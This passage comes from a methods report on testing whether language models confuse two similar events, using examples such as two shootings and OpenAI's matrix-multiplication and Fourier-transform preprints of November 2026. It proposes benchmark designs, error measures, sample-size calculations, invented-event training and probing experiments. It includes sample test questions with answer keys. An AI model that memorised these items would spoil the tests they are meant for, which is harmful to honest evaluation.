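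This does not show that a model represents two similar events separately. A model may not learn about events in the order they happened, especially since developers normally shuffle the text for the main training. Later exposure also changes the signal. When the researchers repeated an earlier set at the end, its position moved to the most recent end of the line. An article about the Brown shooting published months later could have a similar effect. Sets learned one after the other were also harder to tell apart than the first and last sets, and reports of two attacks in one weekend would probably enter the training data together.

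The signal was also much weaker for individual facts. When every person appeared in both training stages but with different questions, a classifier could identify a question's stage only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Thirty more rounds of mixed training removed even that small advantage. A model could therefore encode that it had learned about both attacks recently and still give Bondi's death toll when asked about Brown. To avoid that error, it has to connect each detail to the right event, as it does when it reads about both attacks in its context.

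None of these experiments trained a model on two similar events from the same week and then asked it for the details of each, though other researchers may have done so. Sun and colleagues came closest with their pairs of texts. A direct test could use their method with two invented shootings instead of a colour and a job.

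## How can one test whether a model holds one event or two?

A tester can compare how often a model confuses two similar events with how often it makes the same mistake about an unrelated event. Researchers have published several parts of this test. The other parts and the method of combining them are still proposals, and nobody knows their error rates.

| Part of the test | Status |
|---|---|
| Mixing the right events with ones that match only partly | Published, in SemEval-2018 Task 5 |
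| Adding pages that answer a slightly different question | Published, in TREK |
| Using invented events, so that every answer is known | Published, in the book of invented events |
| Asking questions with a false premise | Published, in Suzgun and colleagues' news test |
| Swapping activations to see what an answer depends on | Published, for names paired with single details |
| Choosing pairs by the time between the events | Proposed |
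| Measuring errors against a matched third event | Proposed |
| Training copies of a model on one event or on two | Proposed |

### Choosing the pairs and a third event

Each pair should consist of two events that share a type and a date but differ in place, participants or outcome, ideally in only one of these. If a model confuses two shootings in different towns but not two in the same town with different victims, it is probably making poor use of place. The tester would also vary the time between the events, using gaps of a few hours, a day, a week, a month and six months.

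Real events months apart may also differ from same-day events in other ways, such as how much coverage they got. If the model gets the reports as context, the tester can avoid this by editing the dates. The same two reports could describe attacks on one Saturday in one version and attacks six months apart in another. The tester would also have to change words such as "yesterday" and any mention of a holiday that no longer fits.

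Half of the questions should be about the earlier event. Hu and colleagues found that nearly all the misleading pages in two existing tests were older than the correct ones, so a model could succeed by always choosing the newest page.

The third event, C, is a baseline for ordinary error. If A and B are shootings, C could be a ferry accident from the same month with about as much coverage as A. Suppose 15 people died in B, and the model answers 15 when asked how many died in A. It may have confused the two shootings, or it may often guess 15 when it is unsure. If it gives 15 just as often for the ferry accident, the resemblance between A and B is probably not the cause.

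### A real pair from November 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI posted two preprints that a model could easily confuse. One determined how many operations it takes to multiply two large matrices, which are grids of numbers, and the other how many it takes to compute a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies. Each gave an upper bound, which shows that some method is that fast, and a matching lower bound, which shows that no method can be much faster. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts seeing the matrix result just before dessert at a dinner party and the Fourier result during dessert.

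The details in this table come from *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) and *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026). Lean is a program that checks proofs.

| | Matrix multiplication | Fourier transform |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Release date | 24 November 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| Kind of result | Matching upper and lower bounds, with a formal version in Lean | Matching upper and lower bounds, with a formal version in Lean |
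| Problem | Multiplying two n × n matrices | Transforming N samples |
| Number of operations | About n^(9/4) | About N × (log N)^(1/2) |
| Exponent | 9/4, on n | 1/2, on log N |
| Length of preprint | 111 pages | 41 pages |

Maier's articles appeared on 30 November and 1 December, so a program that used publication dates would give these results different dates.

The same run of news contains other useful pairs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results as of 7 October, already includes an upper bound of 9/4 for matrices and a Fourier method slightly faster than N log N. The October and November Fourier results share an organisation and a problem, but they are about seven weeks apart and have different bounds. Aaronson also mentions separate proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. A tester could use these proofs as a pair that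 differs mainly in participants.

Testers also need to check dates. Maier says that OpenAI released the October matrix preprint on the 2nd, while OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announces the whole October release, is dated the 6th. A tester who treated these as two releases would wrongly list one event as two in the answer key.

The third event should have the same kind of answer, an exponent. *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a method for the Subset Sum problem that takes about 2^(0.49n) steps, but 0.49 is too close to 1/2. Its result on multiplying whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps is also unsuitable, because it shares the word "multiplication" with one event and "n log n" with the other. A result about simulating a one-tape computer, with an exponent of 2/5, is a better choice. It is still an OpenAI result and probably got less attention than the pair. Both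 facts could make a model more likely to attribute one of the pair's exponents to it, and the test would then underestimate how much the resemblance between A and B matters.

### Writing the questions

| Purpose | Question | Correct answer | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detail of A | What exponent did OpenAI's November 2026 preprint on matrix multiplication determine? | 9/4 | 1/2 |
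| One detail of B | What exponent did OpenAI's November 2026 preprint on the Fourier transform determine? | 1/2 | 9/4 |
| Count | How many preprints did OpenAI post on 24 November 2026 whose main theorem gives the exact cost of a well-known computation? Describe each. | Two | One preprint covering both problems |
| Matching | Which problem has the exponent 9/4, and which has 1/2? | Matrix multiplication has 9/4, and the Fourier transform has 1/2 | The reverse |
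| False premise | How did OpenAI prove that the exponent is 1/2 for matrix multiplication and 9/4 for the Fourier transform? | A reply that points out the swap | An explanation that accepts it |
| Third event | What exponent did OpenAI's October 2026 preprint on simulating a one-tape computer determine? | 2/5 | 9/4 or 1/2 |

The count question is clumsy because "How many results did OpenAI publish?" has no single answer. The Fourier preprint also gives a bound for multiplying polynomials, and the matrix proof relies on companion papers from the same day. *OpenAI Math Collection* groups its 73 papers on theoretical computer science into 40 families, so either number could be the count. The tester would also have to check OpenAI's repository for other preprints that fit the description before using the question.

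The false premise is also weak because a model can reject it using general knowledge, without information about either preprint. Multiplying two n × n matrices produces n² numbers, so the exponent can't be 1/2 or anything else below 2. An exponent of 9/4 on log N would make the Fourier transform slower than the method published in 1965. A better false premise would swap the preprints' page counts, because general knowledge doesn't help with those. The tester should also include a version with a page count from neither preprint, and a true version so that a model can't do well by objecting to everything. If the model accepts the swapped page counts more often than the arbitrary one, the similar event is probably contributing to the error.

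A model trained before 24 November can't have learned these results in training, so the pair tests how it handles two events in its context or in search results.

### Measuring merges, splits and transfers

Each measure counts one kind of error and subtracts how often a comparable error occurs with the third event.

| Measure | Error | Comparison with the third event |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rate | Treating A and B as one event | Treating A and C as one event |
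| Split rate | Treating two reports of A as two events | Treating two reports of C as two events |
| Detail-transfer rate | Giving B's value for A | Giving B's value for C |

For a transfer from B to A, the calculation is:

excess transfer = P(B's value | question about A) − P(B's value | question about C)

P is the share of answers that give B's value. If P is 10% for questions about A and 5% for questions about C, the excess is 5 percentage points. The tester would also measure transfers from A to B, because details may transfer more often from the better-known event than to it.

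To measure splits, the tester needs two reports of one event that disagree slightly, such as the reports giving different start times for the Bondi attack. A model that always answered "two events" would have a merge rate of 0% and a split rate of 100%, so neither rate is informative without the other.

### Why correct details don't guarantee a correct count

Suppose a model has learned only that matrix multiplication goes with 9/4 and the Fourier transform with 1/2. It will answer a question about either exponent correctly, but it would have learned the same associations if OpenAI had published one preprint with two theorems. Questions about the exponents can't distinguish these cases, because the right answers are the same in both.

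Questions about single events also help the model by naming the event. To count, the model has to recall both events without being given their names, recognise that they are separate, and leave out similar events from other dates. The task run by Postma and colleagues showed that a system can be good at finding the right articles and still count badly.

A model that answers "one" may have merged the two events or left one out. It has left one out if it describes only the matrix preprint, and merged them if it describes a single preprint that solves both problems. The tester therefore has to ask for descriptions and score them separately from the number.

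A model can also guess the count correctly, especially if the answer is always two, so some sets should contain one event or three. OpenAI's matrix results could form a set of three, because Maier describes an upper bound below 2.258 in late September, the bound of 9/4 in October and the matching lower bound in November.

### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a transfer rate of 5% from one of 10%. The approximate number of questions needed in each condition is:

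n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09)/0.0025 = 431.2, so the tester needs 432 questions about events with a lookalike and as many about third events.

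The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but four questions about one pair are not, because a model that has merged the events will probably get several of them wrong. If errors within a pair have a correlation of 0.2, the number of questions must be multiplied by 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. The tester would then need about 690 questions in each condition, drawn from 173 pairs. Asking the same question many times would show how consistent the model is, but it wouldn't add pairs.

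Testing whether the time between events matters takes more questions because it involves four rates, each with its own sampling error. If the transfer rate is 10% for same-day pairs and 5% for pairs six months apart, and the comparison rate is 5% for both, then showing that the excess over the comparison rate differs requires about 730 independent questions for each rate.

Rare errors are also hard to compare, since telling a 1% error rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 questions per condition. If a model made no transfers in 432 independent questions, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would still be about 0.7%. The OpenAI pair can therefore illustrate the method but can't be used to estimate an error rate. The Gun Violence Archive could supply hundreds of pairs, at least for tests in which the model gets the reports as context.

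### Training a model on invented events

A researcher can test what a model learns from training by training identical copies of it on different mixes of invented news. The similar events could be the bombings at markets in Arden and Belmont. The unrelated events would be a ferry accident and a factory fire, each with a different death toll, one covered heavily and the other lightly.

| Copy of the model | Arden bombing | Belmont bombing | Ferry accident | Factory fire | Other articles |
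|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bombing | 500 | 0 | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Two bombings, equal coverage | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| Two bombings, unequal coverage | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50 | 450 |

Each copy gets 1,550 articles, so differences in the results can't come from the total amount of training. The articles about each event should vary in wording, like the biographies that worked best for Allen-Zhu and Li.

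The researcher would then make three main comparisons:

- **The Arden bombing with and without Belmont.** The copy trained on one bombing has never encountered Belmont's death toll, so it can give that number for Arden only by chance. If the copy trained on both with equal coverage gives it more often, learning about Belmont caused the difference.
- **The Belmont bombing and the factory fire under unequal coverage.** Both have 50 articles, but only Belmont has a better-known lookalike. If the model gives Arden's toll for Belmont more often than for the fire, light coverage alone can't explain the errors.
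- **Different degrees of unequal coverage.** Additional copies could have two, five or fifty times as many articles about Arden as about Belmont. This would test whether the law of overshadowing holds for reports of similar events.

The researcher should also take the copy trained only on the Arden bombing and ask it about Belmont. It should answer that it doesn't know. Giving Arden's toll would be a merge error, which a real model might also make if its training data ended between two attacks.

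One set of four events isn't enough to estimate a rate. A single training run could include many sets, but each set should use types of event that the others don't, because in a run with a hundred market bombings, every bombing would resemble 99 others. The researcher would also repeat the training with the articles in a different order and with the towns' roles reversed, in case one name or death toll is easier to learn.

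### Looking inside the model

If the researcher has access to the model's internal values, a linear probe can show whether they contain information about which event is which. A probe is a simple classifier that calculates a score from an activation vector h:

score = w · h + b

The researcher fits w and b to examples so that positive scores mean Arden and negative scores mean Belmont. If the examples contained the towns' names, the probe could succeed just by detecting them. The examples should therefore identify each bombing by details the model learned in training, such as "the bomb in the blue van" for Arden and "the bomb by the fruit stall" for Belmont. The researcher would fit the probe on some of these details and test it on others, such as the name of a hospital. Success on the new details would suggest that the model connects them to the right bombing.

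The same probe should fail on a copy of the model that never trained on these articles. If it succeeds there, it is probably relying on a difference in wording between the two sets of descriptions.

A probe can pass this check even if the model confuses the events when it answers, because the activations may contain information the model doesn't use. For example, the probe could identify the right bombing every time while the model gives Arden's death toll for both.

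Swapping activations tests whether the information affects the answer. The steps resemble Feng and Steinhardt's test of binding vectors:

1. The researcher asks how many people died in the bombing with the blue van and records the activation at "van".
2. The researcher asks how many died in the bombing by the fruit stall and replaces the activation at "stall" with the recorded one.
3. If the answer changes from Belmont's toll to Arden's, the swapped activation influences which event the model draws on.

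The researcher can repeat the swap with questions about the date and the suspect. If all the answers change to Arden's, the model probably has a common representation for that event. If only the death toll changes, the model may store the details separately, which would make it easier for one detail to move to the wrong event. As a check, the researcher can insert an activation from a question about the ferry accident, which should not produce Arden's details.

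A swap that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may have merged the bombings, or the information may be at another word or in another layer. Outside researchers can run these tests only on models whose weights are public, so they have to test most commercial chatbots by asking them questions.

### What could distort the results

A correct answer can become wrong after the tester writes it down. Hu and colleagues checked the answer keys of their tests for mistakes. Of the mistakes they found, 76% were answers that had since changed, and in another 10%, the source page no longer supported the answer.

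This problem arose with the OpenAI pair within two weeks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that two outside mathematicians found another important result inside the matrix paper, a lower bound for checking whether every item in a list is different. A key that gave "two" as the number of results could then be challenged. On 1 December, Maier wrote that an outsider had rebuilt the formal proof for the Fourier transform, but not the one for matrices. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an audit site had rebuilt the matrix proof too by 5 December. The question "Which of the two proofs has an outsider rebuilt?" therefore needs a date, and the tester should recheck the key before every run.

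Test questions can also leak into training data. A model trained on an answer key that lists the preprints as two separate events could pass the test by repeating the key. Testers can keep some pairs private and compare scores on private and public pairs, or write new pairs from recent news. With invented events, they can change the names and numbers for each run.

A model can use clues in a question to answer correctly without knowing about the events. The plural in "OpenAI's results of 24 November" suggests that there was more than one, and a question that mentions a logarithm points to the Fourier transform. To find such clues, the tester can give the questions to a model trained before the events, without reports or search. If it does better than chance, the questions need rewriting.

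A source's web address can be a clue too. When Hu and colleagues swapped the web addresses of correct and fake pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 23.6 percentage points. If reports on A come from a well-known newspaper and reports on B from an obscure site, the model may favour A's details for that reason alone. The tester can remove the addresses or give both events the same mix of sources.

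Search has to be off when testing what a model learned in training. The tester can check that it is off by including questions about events after the model's training data ended, which the model shouldn't be able to answer reliably. With search on, a question about the Fourier result could lead the model to Maier's article on it, which mentions that the matrix result belongs to the same release. The model could then count two results correctly even if it had learned nothing about either in training.
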